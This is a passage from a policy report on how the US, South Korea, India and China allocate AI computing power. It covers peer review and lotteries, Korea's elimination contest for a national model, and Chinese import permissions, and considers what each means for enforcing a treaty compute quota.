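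Funding was also uncertain as Genesis passed its first anniversary. Congress had not agreed its 2027 budget, and both chambers had rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at DOE. Industry had pledged $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

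University researchers outside Genesis could lose more from budget cuts than from any change at Frontier. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects the agency to be priced out of the most powerful computing in any case. She argues in FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda* that researchers can still test new ideas on systems one level down if they stay within "shooting distance" of the top.

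### How well panels choose

Most of the evidence on peer review comes from research grants, which panels award much as INCITE awards supercomputer time. This evidence suggests reviewers can recognise weak proposals but disagree a great deal about the rest.

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent 150 NSF proposals to a second set of reviewers, whose ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the funding decisions. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to rate 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than their ratings of different applications. However, NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with one another. INCITE's committee faces the same kind of choice when it leaves out 50 projects that its panels thought worth supporting.

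Nicholas Graves and colleagues measured how many applications fall in this uncertain middle. They took the panel scores for 2,705 Australian medical proposals from 2009 and repeatedly recalculated the results as if slightly different sets of reviewers had scored them. Nine per cent of the proposals won funding every time, 61 per cent never did, and 29 per cent won or lost depending on the reviewers.

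Review panels have some skill at predicting which projects will be productive. Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that, among more than 130,000 NIH grants, those with better review scores led to more publications, citations and patents, even after allowing for the applicants' earlier record. But other researchers reanalysed the data and found that scores predicted little among the best-rated grants. INCITE's technical reviewers have an advantage over ordinary grant panels because they can look at the measured speed of applicants' code.

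Some funders therefore use a partial lottery. Reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund the few outstanding ones, and draw the remaining winners at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council has done this for one type of grant since 2013. Mengyao Liu and colleagues surveyed its applicants and found that 63 per cent accepted the method for those grants, though most said it had not reduced the time they spent applying. The British Academy began a similar scheme in 2022 and reported that its awards went to a more diverse group of researchers and universities.

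A lottery among INCITE's 125 worthwhile proposals would probably lose little scientific value, and nobody could influence the result by knowing committee members. It also wouldn't attract speculators like those who entered the FCC's licence lotteries to sell what they won, because INCITE winners have to use their time for the work they proposed.

### Established groups and the cost of applying

Peer review also tends to favour people who have already won grants. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied young Dutch scientists who had scored just above or just below the cutoff for a grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often.

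INCITE tries to offset this by committing 10 per cent of its time to researchers who are within ten years of their doctorate and have not led an INCITE project before. In the 2026 round they received 16 per cent of the time. Reviewers found 89 per cent of the early-career proposals worth supporting, but only 13 of the 37 applicants (35 per cent) won time, compared with 46 per cent for all new proposals. With so few applicants, this is weak evidence of bias. The requirement for performance tests may matter more, because established teams already know how to run code on thousands of nodes.

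Applying also takes time. Danielle Herbert and colleagues estimated that Australian researchers spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 medical grant proposals in 2012, an average of 34 working days each, and only about a fifth succeeded. If INCITE proposals took as long, 142 of them would take about 22 working years, or $4.4 million at $200,000 a year. Berrill and colleagues valued an average award at several million dollars. At $3 million each, 75 awards would be worth $225 million, and the applications would cost about 2 per cent of that.

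The cost can be much higher when many teams compete for small awards. Genesis attracted more than 5,000 proposals for 297 projects, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. If each took only ten working days, together they would cost about $45 million, or 15 per cent of the $293 million DOE announced for the programme in March. Competition for the import licences Krueger studied wasted resources in the same way. Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom showed in 2019 that as awards become scarcer, competing for them can waste as much value as the research produces, and that a partial lottery reduces this waste.

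### Public machines and private clusters

The public machines are small by AI companies' standards. Each of Frontier's 39,424 AMD chips can perform 383 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format, so Frontier equals about 15,300 H100s. Aurora has 63,744 Intel chips, each somewhat slower than an H100. Elon Musk's xAI opened a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 2024 and soon doubled the number of chips, and AI companies have built larger sites since. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers, up from 40 per cent in 2019.

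All the Frontier time that INCITE awarded for 2026 would yield about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP if every chip ran AI work at its peak speed. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore use five years of INCITE's Frontier time. But a single award the size of Hagen's Frontier allocation would be enough for about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the training limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so inspectors enforcing a strict agreement would have to monitor scientists too.

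### Many projects or one training run

Dividing compute among many projects limits the effect of a peer review panel's mistakes. If a panel chooses well 70 per cent of the time and makes 40 equal awards, about 28 should turn out well, and the number will rarely fall below 22 or rise above 34. If the same panel gives all the compute to one training run, there is a 30 per cent chance that all of it goes to the wrong project.

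Science projects are also easier to trim than frontier training runs. A physicist who gets 70 per cent of the time he requested can calculate fewer nuclei and still publish the results. A developer that gets 70 per cent of the compute for a frontier run ends up with a weaker model, which may be worth far less if a rival has a better one. If the committee trimmed developers' requests as it trims scientists', it would leave several developers with runs too small to compete.

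Timing is another obstacle. INCITE applicants had to file by June 2026 for access in February 2027, and a frontier developer's plans could change completely in those eight months. The developer would also have to show its training methods to experts, most of whom would work for its competitors or have worked there recently. INCITE asks reviewers to sign nondisclosure agreements before they see trade secrets, but a rival's employee would still remember any good ideas they saw. If the panel excluded everyone with such ties, few people who understood frontier training would be left, and officials would end up making the decision themselves.

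A panel would suit the science reserve much better. In the running example, universities receive 5,000 of the country's 100,000 H100-equivalents. The median INCITE award on Frontier equals about 124 H100s running all year, so the reserve would support about 40 projects of that size. It would support fewer if part of it went to small requests under rules like ACCESS's.

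## Government-bought AI chips in South Korea and India

South Korea's government buys AI chips and shares them among start-ups, universities and ministries, much as American science agencies use expert panels to divide supercomputer time among researchers. It also makes the country's leading developers compete for larger blocks of chips in a contest that drops the weakest teams at each stage. India pays part of developers' bills for renting chips and has picked a dozen groups to build national models.

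### What South Korea bought

In 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT spent 1.46 trillion won (about $1.1 billion) on about 13,000 Nvidia chips. Three cloud companies, Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao, run the chips in their own data centres and use some of them for their own business. The government kept about 80 per cent of the chips.

In 2026 the South Korean government spent another 2.08 trillion won on 9,704 newer chips, which Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group will run. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reports that these are equivalent to about 19,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. One B200 is equivalent to roughly 2.3 H100s.

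Bidders for the 2026 contract proposed how many chips they would keep, and those that left more to the government scored higher, according to ZDNet Korea's *National GPU Expansion Gets Under Way* (2026). In effect, the ministry paid the cloud companies partly in chips. The three winners will keep 3,328, so the government's share fell to 66 per cent. Memory and storage had become more expensive, which may have weakened the ministry's bargaining position.

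### Start-ups, universities and ministries

The ministry began handing out the 2025 chips in March 2026. The table combines the first awards, reported in Asia Today's *Ministry Begins Full GPU Supply*, with a separate allocation for government projects described by the law firm Shin & Kim.

| Recipients | Chips | Successful applications |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2,624 | 159 of 514 for all three groups |
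| Small firms and start-ups | 1,288 | |
| Research institutes | 312 | |
| Government projects | 2,832 | 52 of 121 |

The 159 winners outside government received about 27 chips each on average. Large companies could not apply. The ministry later offered smaller firms about 2,000 more chips for up to four months.

Universities and institutes pay nothing, and firms pay 5 to 10 per cent of the market price, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Support 4,000 Government-Secured GPUs*. At the $5 an hour in the running example, a firm would pay 25 to 50 cents an hour. At that price it has little reason to return chips it barely needs, so the ministry has to check how chips are used. It reviews the government projects every month and can take chips back if a project uses them too little or for another purpose. When a project starts late, other applicants can use its chips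 in the meantime.

### The contest for a national model

In June 2025 the ministry launched a contest to build a Korean language model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models. It chose five teams in August, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI. Each team combined a lead developer with universities and companies that might use its model. The ministry planned to review them about every six months and drop one team each time until two were left.

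Each team received 768 B200s in the first half of 2026, and those still in the contest were promised about 1,000 for the second half. Renting 1,000 for six months costs about 40 billion won, or $30 million. At peak speed, they would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. They would take 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a scale that the looser treaty proposals would still permit.

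### What counts as home-grown

The ministry required teams to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud, a favourite, because the company had fine-tuned foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea's sovereign AI project*. Naver had used an image-processing component from the Chinese company Alibaba, but argued that the core of its model was its own. The founder of another start-up accused Upstage of copying a Chinese model, but apologised after Upstage opened its training records to outside experts.

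Officials can check training records, but they also have to decide how much borrowing to allow. A strict rule wastes compute because developers have to retrain parts they could download for free. This waste would matter more under a national allowance, where the chip-hours would come out of a fixed total.

The ministry had also dropped NC AI for its low score, which left three teams instead of the planned four. It then opened a place that the original rules had not provided for. Naver and NC AI declined to apply, as did Kakao, which had failed to make the first five. An industry insider quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) said many companies saw little to gain for the risk. Motif Technologies, a start-up, took the place.

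### How the scoring eliminated Motif

In August the ministry dropped Motif too, although its model had the best score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international ranking that combines several tests. Motif objected, and the ministry published the full results once the other teams agreed. The table uses the figures in Segye Ilbo's *Motif, First on Benchmarks, Dropped From Contest*. The user scores are each total minus the other columns.

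| Team | Index score | Points for index (of 25) | Korean tests (of 15) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.8 | 13.4 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 9.4 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.8 | 12.8 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 47 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Ten outside experts gave the expert scores. The users were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public.

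*Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports Motif's complaint that the formula shrank its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four points. The ministry had in effect divided each index score by four. If it had given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have finished with 78.9 and LG with 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated. LG would also have come last if the ministry had left out the user scores.

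In the ministry's defence, it had agreed the weights with the teams beforehand, and it wanted models that Korean companies would use. It also asked Artificial Analysis to investigate claims of training to the test, and the company found no evidence of systematic memorisation. But Motif asked whether users had known whose model they were testing, which matters when a small start-up competes with LG and SK Telecom. The agency that runs the contest rejected Motif's objection in September (Kim, 2026, *Motif's Objection Dismissed*).

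Motif said it was not trying to overturn the result. If a national allowance had been at stake, it probably would have gone to court, and a judge would have had to consider whether officials were allowed to divide by four.

### Second thoughts in Seoul

By then the ministry was doubting its own design, and the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether a system set up a year and a half earlier could still be valid when AI was changing every three to six months. In September, Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the ministry was reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation at all.

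The South Korean government decided to continue its sovereign model project and will choose two winners from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in February 2027. It plans to start a separate frontier programme in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026). The government would invest the money rather than give it away, and it expects private investors to put in at least as much. It plans to invite applications once parliament passes the 2027 budget.

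The vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, told iNews24 that companies and experts had agreed that Korea could not catch up by spreading chips among competitors (Ahn, 2026). The ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. Bae told parliament in October that he dropped this idea because increasing each team's chips from about 1,000 to 10,000 or more would look like favouritism (Newspim, 2026). He had not yet decided whether to set up a new company or how much of it the public would own.

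An opposition lawmaker, Park Jeong-ha, objected that a company with capital of 16 trillion won could amount to an exclusive privilege. Cho and Min (2026) point out in the newspaper Seoul Shinmun that start-ups could also lose out, since large companies have the capital and data centres that such a venture needs. Ryu promised outsiders a fair chance, but in November Newspim reported, in an article on LG's latest model (2026), that the ministry would offer the two finalists a place first.

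### India's subsidised hours

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about ₹104 billion ($1.25 billion) over five years. Private data-centre companies bid to supply most of the chips at an hourly price, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill instead of buying those chips itself. By early 2026 the scheme listed more than 38,000 chips at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 (well under a dollar) an hour. Chinese cities subsidise computing in a similar way.

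In April 2025 India's government picked Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, as the first developer of a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 H100s for six months. That is nearly twice the computing power of a Korean team's 1,000 B200s over the same period. The government chose three more start-ups in May and eight further groups in September. The largest award, about ₹9.9 billion ($110 million), went to BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. In February 2026 Sarvam presented models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the values set during training).

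India has so far added developers instead of eliminating them. This has spared firms a public defeat, but it has spread government support across twelve groups, several of which build specialised models and don't compete with Sarvam.

### Staged elimination or a single award

Suppose a government has 4,000 chips for two years and wants to end up with strong developers. It could start with five teams, drop one every six months and divide the chips equally among those still competing.

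| Six-month stage | Teams | Chips per team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 800 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 1,333 |
| 4 | 2 | 2,000 |

The two finalists would together use 64 per cent of the chip time, and the three eliminated teams would use the rest. A single winner chosen at the start could use all of it, about three times as much as either finalist. But officials would have to pick that winner before seeing what any team could do with the chips.

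Staged elimination therefore gives officials information about developers, which is more useful when they know little to begin with. In Korea, hardly anyone would have picked Motif in 2025, but it built the highest-scoring model a year later. The ministry then eliminated Motif despite its benchmark results.

The contest also keeps several developers training for longer than a single award would. But it can hurt the companies it eliminates. Cho and Min report that their share prices fell sharply, and that the industry complained that elimination stigmatized firms with good technology. Publishing the scores and letting eliminated teams keep a smaller share of chips for a while would partly remedy this.

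Repeated rounds also make developers more dependent on the ministry. A team that will lose its chips in six months has a strong incentive to build whatever the next evaluation rewards. LG had the lowest benchmark score in the second round. By November it had released an improved model and said that its combined performance on 24 tests had risen by more than 70 per cent in eight weeks. The new model supported two languages, down from ten. LG may have had other reasons for dropping languages, but a team preparing for a test would make the same choice.

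The ministry also changes the development targets every six months to keep up with foreign models. Officials could use the same power to demand safety testing or better security, and a developer hoping to get through the next round would find it hard to refuse. This leverage is probably the strongest argument for staged allocation in a country that wants control over its frontier developers.

Officials making a single large award have the most influence over developers just before they choose the winner. Afterwards the country has one developer that it cannot easily replace, so a threat to take away its chips is less believable. Korea's plan to invest in the frontier developer could give the state a vote on the board, but it would also give the treasury a reason to want the company to succeed commercially.

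### Chips the state does not own

Neither government controls most of its country's AI chips. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips, of which about 50,000 were to go to the government. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver were to buy most of the rest. A Korean company that loses the contest can still train on chips it owns or rents.

The ministry dropped Naver's model in January 2026, then hired Naver's cloud business to run 4,120 of the chips bought that year. The cloud companies may use the chips they keep to improve their own models, so Naver could still train on hardware the ministry paid for, despite its elimination.

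A national compute allowance under a treaty would remove these alternatives, because it would also cover chips that firms had bought themselves. A developer dropped from a contest for the whole allowance would have to stop training, however good its model was. A government that wanted to copy the Korean contest would therefore need to limit it to part of the allowance and leave enough of the rest for the losers to buy.

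Firms would also have much more to lose than the Korean teams did. Those teams competed for publicly funded computing power, and the losers kept what they already had. The ministry could respond to complaints in 2026 by buying more chips, which a fixed allowance would rule out.

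## How the Chinese state distributes computing power

The Chinese state tries to direct computing power that private companies pay for as well as its own, whereas South Korea's ministry can direct only the chips it bought. China is joining data centres into a national network, local governments pay part of small firms' rent, and officials decide which companies may import Nvidia chips and which get priority for chips made in China. No Chinese law divides a national total among users, but the import permissions already ration Nvidia chips company by company.

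### The national network

Most Chinese demand for computing is in the east, where data centres are expensive to build and run. The west has plenty of solar and wind power but few customers. The East Data, West Computing programme therefore steers construction towards eight hub regions. By the end of March 2026 the hubs held more than 80 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). Qingyang, in the western province of Gansu, had no large server halls when the government made it a hub in 2021. Four years later it had more than 110,000 PFLOPS, a unit of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

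*China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, put the national total at 1.882 million PFLOPS at the end of March, 2.5 times the level a year earlier. That is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents if officials counted operations in a 16-bit format.

Engineers at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen run a test platform that displays computing capacity across the country. In June it covered 1.37 million PFLOPS, about 72 per cent of the national total, but monitoring a data centre gives officials much less power than the word "network" suggests.

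| Power | What it lets officials do | How far China had got |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Learn where chips are and how busy they are | About 72% of AI capacity in June 2026 |
| Scheduling | Send a customer's job to a data centre that has offered to take it | Provincial platforms are joining a national one, with just over 1,000 registered firms in July 2025 |
| Ordering | Make a data centre run, refuse or stop a job | National plans do not set out a general power to do this |

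Suppose a university in Wuhan needs 500 chips for a week and a data centre in Gansu has 2,000 idle. An official who can monitor the network knows about the idle chips. A scheduling platform can send the job there if the two sides agree on a price. Only a power to order how chips are used would let the official forbid the job, or make the data centre drop a paying customer to take it. A quota needs monitoring and the power to give orders, but it could work without scheduling if officials could count each user's chip-hours and cut off users who reached their limit.

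Chinese plans have mostly dealt with scheduling, and in cautious language. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), which the industry ministry issued with five other bodies, would "encourage all parties to explore" a scheduling system with several levels. MIIT's *Computing Power Infrastructure Enhancement Challenge Campaign* (2025) was still inviting companies to develop the technology for managing AI computing. A China Mobile manager who works on scheduling told People's Daily that people in the field still had to settle whether the country needed a single scheduling authority and how participants should share the proceeds.

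The national marketplace is also young. Zhu (2025), in *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, reports that ten provinces had connected their local platforms by August 2025. The plan was to reach 20 by the end of that year and all 31 by 2028. More than 100 suppliers had joined, but only about 1,000 customers had registered, which is very few for a country of China's size, and not all of them had necessarily rented computing power.

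The state may come to own much more of the network. HK01's *Bloomberg: Mainland Plans 2 Trillion Yuan for Data Centres* summarises a June 2026 Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that agencies were drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state companies would run most of the sites, and officials hoped to link them by 2028. As owner, the state could order these companies to take or refuse computing jobs. But the plan was at an early stage, and its budget left out spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. It was also unclear how these firms' data centres, which would matter most to a quota on frontier training, would fit in.

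### Vouchers for small firms

Local governments use vouchers to lower the price of computing for small firms. A firm rents chips from a local data centre and the government pays part of the bill. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* lists schemes in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Chengdu and Ningbo and in the provinces of Henan and Shandong, though some were still planned or had just begun taking applications.

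Shanghai's computing voucher scheme is the largest, with 600 million yuan ($84 million), and covers up to 80 per cent of the cost of renting computing power. Chengdu started its scheme in 2023 and later pledged 100 million yuan for research institutions. Shandong set aside 30 million yuan. The schemes are mainly open to small and medium-sized enterprises.

If Shanghai spent its whole budget at the 80 per cent rate, it would support about $105 million of rentals. At $2 an hour, the cost of supplying an H100 in the running example, that would pay for 53 million chip-hours, or about 6,000 H100s running for a year. That much computing power is useful to a city's start-ups but is roughly 0.3 per cent of the officially counted national capacity.

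There is little evidence of how much firms use the vouchers. Tom's Hardware reports budgets and discount rates, but not how many vouchers were redeemed or how many firms could not otherwise have afforded the chips. In April 2026 the industry ministry announced a campaign that runs to the end of 2028, which suggests it thought small firms still needed help. *China explores 'token banks' for SMEs* (Cheng, 2026) describes the ministry's plans for more vouchers and for "computing power banks", where a company could deposit idle capacity and withdraw it later. The bank would have to lend each idle hour to someone else and give the depositor a different hour later.

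Firms don't have to use vouchers, and data centres can sell to other customers. Today a data centre with idle chips can serve a voucher holder without turning anyone away. Under a national allowance with no spare capacity, the voucher would let its holder outbid someone else. A firm that values an hour at $1 could offer $5 with an 80 per cent voucher, enough to match the marginal user in the running example. If every user had the same voucher, each could bid five times as much for the same fixed supply, so the price would rise fivefold and the owners of the chips would receive the subsidy.

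### Permission to buy Nvidia chips

China's firmest control is over imported chips. The United States barred sales of Nvidia's H200 to China until December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved customers buy it. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. The United States later approved ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government let in far fewer chips than it had allowed.

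In July 2026 The Information, a technology publication, reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of foreign chips for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference. According to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts thought Beijing hoped to ease a temporary training bottleneck without giving up its aim of self-sufficiency.

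| Claim | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US limit for ByteDance and for Tencent | Up to 100,000 H200s each | Financial Times, two unnamed people |
| Total that Beijing might approve | Fewer than 200,000 | The Information |
| Chips let into the mainland | About 10,000 each for several large firms | Financial Times and Reuters, unnamed people |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Reuters, two unnamed people |
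| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter to 25 October | $2.4 billion | Nvidia |

Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that regulators told companies they could keep the chips in Hong Kong, outside the mainland's customs border. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run most of them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

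The stockpile figure, which Reuters published in November and which appears in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at an assumed $20,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 H200s, and American officials had called earlier shipments trivial. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of the chips and not have recorded them as sales. If not, the stockpile is probably much smaller than reported.

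The evidence that China limits chip imports is stronger than the evidence of how large the limit is. In The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, an Nvidia spokesperson complained on the record about "China's own limit on US imports". Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company had stopped shipping these products to China. Nvidia didn't explain why. The Chinese ministries that would issue the permissions did not comment to Reuters, and there are no public criteria that a rejected firm could use in an appeal.

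Permission is worth a lot of money. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. If a company with permission paid something like the old price, it would save around $600,000 on each server, which is $75,000 a chip, or $750 million on 10,000 chips. The estimate is rough because few servers change hands at the unofficial price. The price gap gives companies a strong reason to please the officials who decide, and gives intermediaries a reason to smuggle. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had already come in by indirect routes, much as refiners got round the ban on selling crude quotas.

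### Priority for chips made in China

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese authorities were also influencing who received chips from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. They were trying to put Huawei first, whose AI chips SMIC manufactures. Asia Business Daily's *China Faces AI Chip Shortage Amid U.S. Restrictions* summarises the report. The Journal article, as carried by Magzter, also said that DeepSeek had delayed a model because it lacked chips.

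Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see competition for that capacity as a more immediate limit on replacing Nvidia than the quality of Chinese designs. A contributor's column on TMTPost, *Huawei 43%, Cambricon 11%*, gives those two firms' shares of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026. If the numbers are right, the other 13 designers would share less than half, but the column is weak evidence for exact percentages.

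The government also steers demand for chips. Xataka's *La trampa del 80%* says that state-owned data centres had to use Chinese chips for at least half of their needs from about August 2025, and that the 2-trillion-yuan plan would raise this to 80 per cent. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* says the order was stricter and allowed state-backed centres to use only Chinese chips. Private firms have more freedom, though Bloomberg reported in August 2026 that Beijing had also told them to find alternatives to Nvidia. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* reports that Chinese technology executives surveyed by Bloomberg in June 2026 expected local chips to take 46 per cent of their spending on AI processors over the next year, up from 30 per cent.

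The Chinese state distributes computing power as a form of industrial policy. It aims to give Chinese chip designers customers and factory time, and AI developers get whatever computing power is left.

### The market's "decisive role"

On 18 June 2026 Li Chao, a spokesperson for the planning agency, said that market forces would play a decisive role in developing the national computing network, and promised government coordination and policy guidance.

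Her claim is fair for much of the network. Customers choose whether to use the platforms, voucher holders pick a supplier, and People's Daily expects prices to match supply with demand. But her claim doesn't fit the supply of chips to the data centres. ByteDance had American permission to buy 100,000 H200s and the money to pay for them, but it reportedly received about 10,000, fewer than it would have bought in a market.

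State control and a market can coexist because officials decide how many of the best chips are available to rent but leave much of the trade in computing time alone. Someone in Shenzhen, for example, can rent an hour of chip time at a market price. The American oil tickets similarly combined an official limit with private swaps.

Buckley and Barnes report in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that the Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission coordinates the drive for more computing power. The commission ranks above the ministries, and its head is Ding Xuexiang, one of the party's seven top leaders. It doesn't publish its plans or budgets, so outsiders can't tell whether it sets the companies' chip allotments itself.

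### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimated in November 2026 that rented foreign capacity made up about a fifth of China's AI computing power. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share was a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Its April estimate of the overall share, which used an earlier model, was more than a third, so the figure could easily change again. Three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, account for about 94 per cent of the foreign capacity that can be tracked.

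Beijing once encouraged this, telling officials in the 2023 action plan to support Chinese companies that built computing facilities overseas. American law allowed the rentals because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that a company selling computing time was not exporting a chip, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

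The bureau changed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know gives Chinese-owned firms access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centres count together towards the limit and that the rule covers access through intermediaries. Data centres already above the limit had 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

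The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the videos or products a user sees. ChinaTalk thinks that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is the main customer at the two largest Johor sites, so the exemption could be large if officials interpret it broadly. The rule also doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it vigorously.

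A Chinese quota would be hard to enforce on machines that Chinese firms rent abroad. The monitoring platform in Shenzhen covers data centres in China, and Chinese customs has no authority over chips shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. Beijing could order ByteDance to rent less, since its parent company is in China, but it would have to rely on the company's records or on Malaysian officials to check compliance.

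An international agreement would therefore have to specify whose allowance those chips count towards. If it counted chips by location, Johor's would fall under Malaysia's allowance. If the one-fifth estimate is correct, Chinese developers could then use a quarter more computing power than China's count showed. Counting by the user's nationality would close that gap, but every data centre in the world would have to know who owns its customers. Under the American rule, foreign data centres are already asked for this information, and a refusal is treated as a warning sign.

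If the rule holds, it will also give Beijing more influence over its own developers. A company that can't rent computing power in Malaysia has to use chips that the Chinese state lets in or chips that SMIC makes, and officials influence both. Investors seem to expect this. Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) reported on 1 December that shares in Chinese chip suppliers had jumped.

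### Labs, small firms and idle machines

The reported import permissions went to several large companies in similar amounts. This avoids favouring a single company, but 10,000 H200s are too few to train a frontier model, since a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take that many chips more than three years. Until November, companies with enough money could also rent large clusters abroad, so access depended on money as well as official favour.

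The permissions still favour established firms. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia card that American rules allow, worth over $35 billion in total, though one source said buyers might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of their orders. Alibaba can also use processors from its own chip unit, while a start-up has neither option. DeepSeek was among the firms that reportedly could apply for H200s, which suggests that officials will include an independent lab once it is famous. How an unknown lab would gain access is much less clear.

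Huawei's priority at SMIC also creates a problem for developers that depend on its chips, because Huawei competes with them by training its own models and selling cloud computing. Officials could use their influence to make Huawei supply its rivals, but the reports that describe them giving it priority don't mention any such condition.

Small firms do better with the vouchers and local platforms if they need only modest amounts of computing power. In Hubei, China Mobile's provincial branch pools idle capacity from many owners so that start-ups can rent it instead of buying machines. These schemes don't help a small firm train a large model, because that would take thousands of good chips in one place.

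China has had idle machines and a chip shortage at the same time. Tom's Hardware reported that some data centres ran at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity after the building boom. The 2023 plan had already called for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the racks were in use. Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of SMIC, has warned that hurried construction could leave data centres idle, and compared it to building motorways before there is traffic. Yet by April 2026 the industry ministry was trying to ease a growing shortage. A half-empty data centre doesn't relieve a shortage of H200s if it is in the wrong place or has chips that developers find hard to use.

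Scheduling can fill some of the half-empty centres, especially with work that can wait. But the state's import policy also leaves computing capacity idle. If 600,000 H200s really are sitting in Hong Kong, their capacity equals nearly a third of the national total that officials counted in March. If the number is 120,000, it equals about 6 per cent.

### Could this machinery carry out a quota?

The monitoring platform misses 28 per cent of official capacity, which on the 16-bit assumption is about 520,000 H100-equivalents, enough for several frontier clusters. The official total may also be too low. ChinaTalk's figures imply roughly 4.8 million H100-equivalents inside China in November, while the official total would have reached only about 3.5 million by then if it had kept growing at the same pace. The gap could come from different methods or from chips that no ministry has counted.

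According to foreign officials who spoke anonymously to Buckley and Barnes, China's Ministry of State Security has been helping companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips for at least two years. China calls the related espionage allegations fabrication. If the officials are right, one part of the government is helping to bring in chips that another part would have to register. These chips would be hard to count, because companies would be unlikely to declare them to an international inspector.

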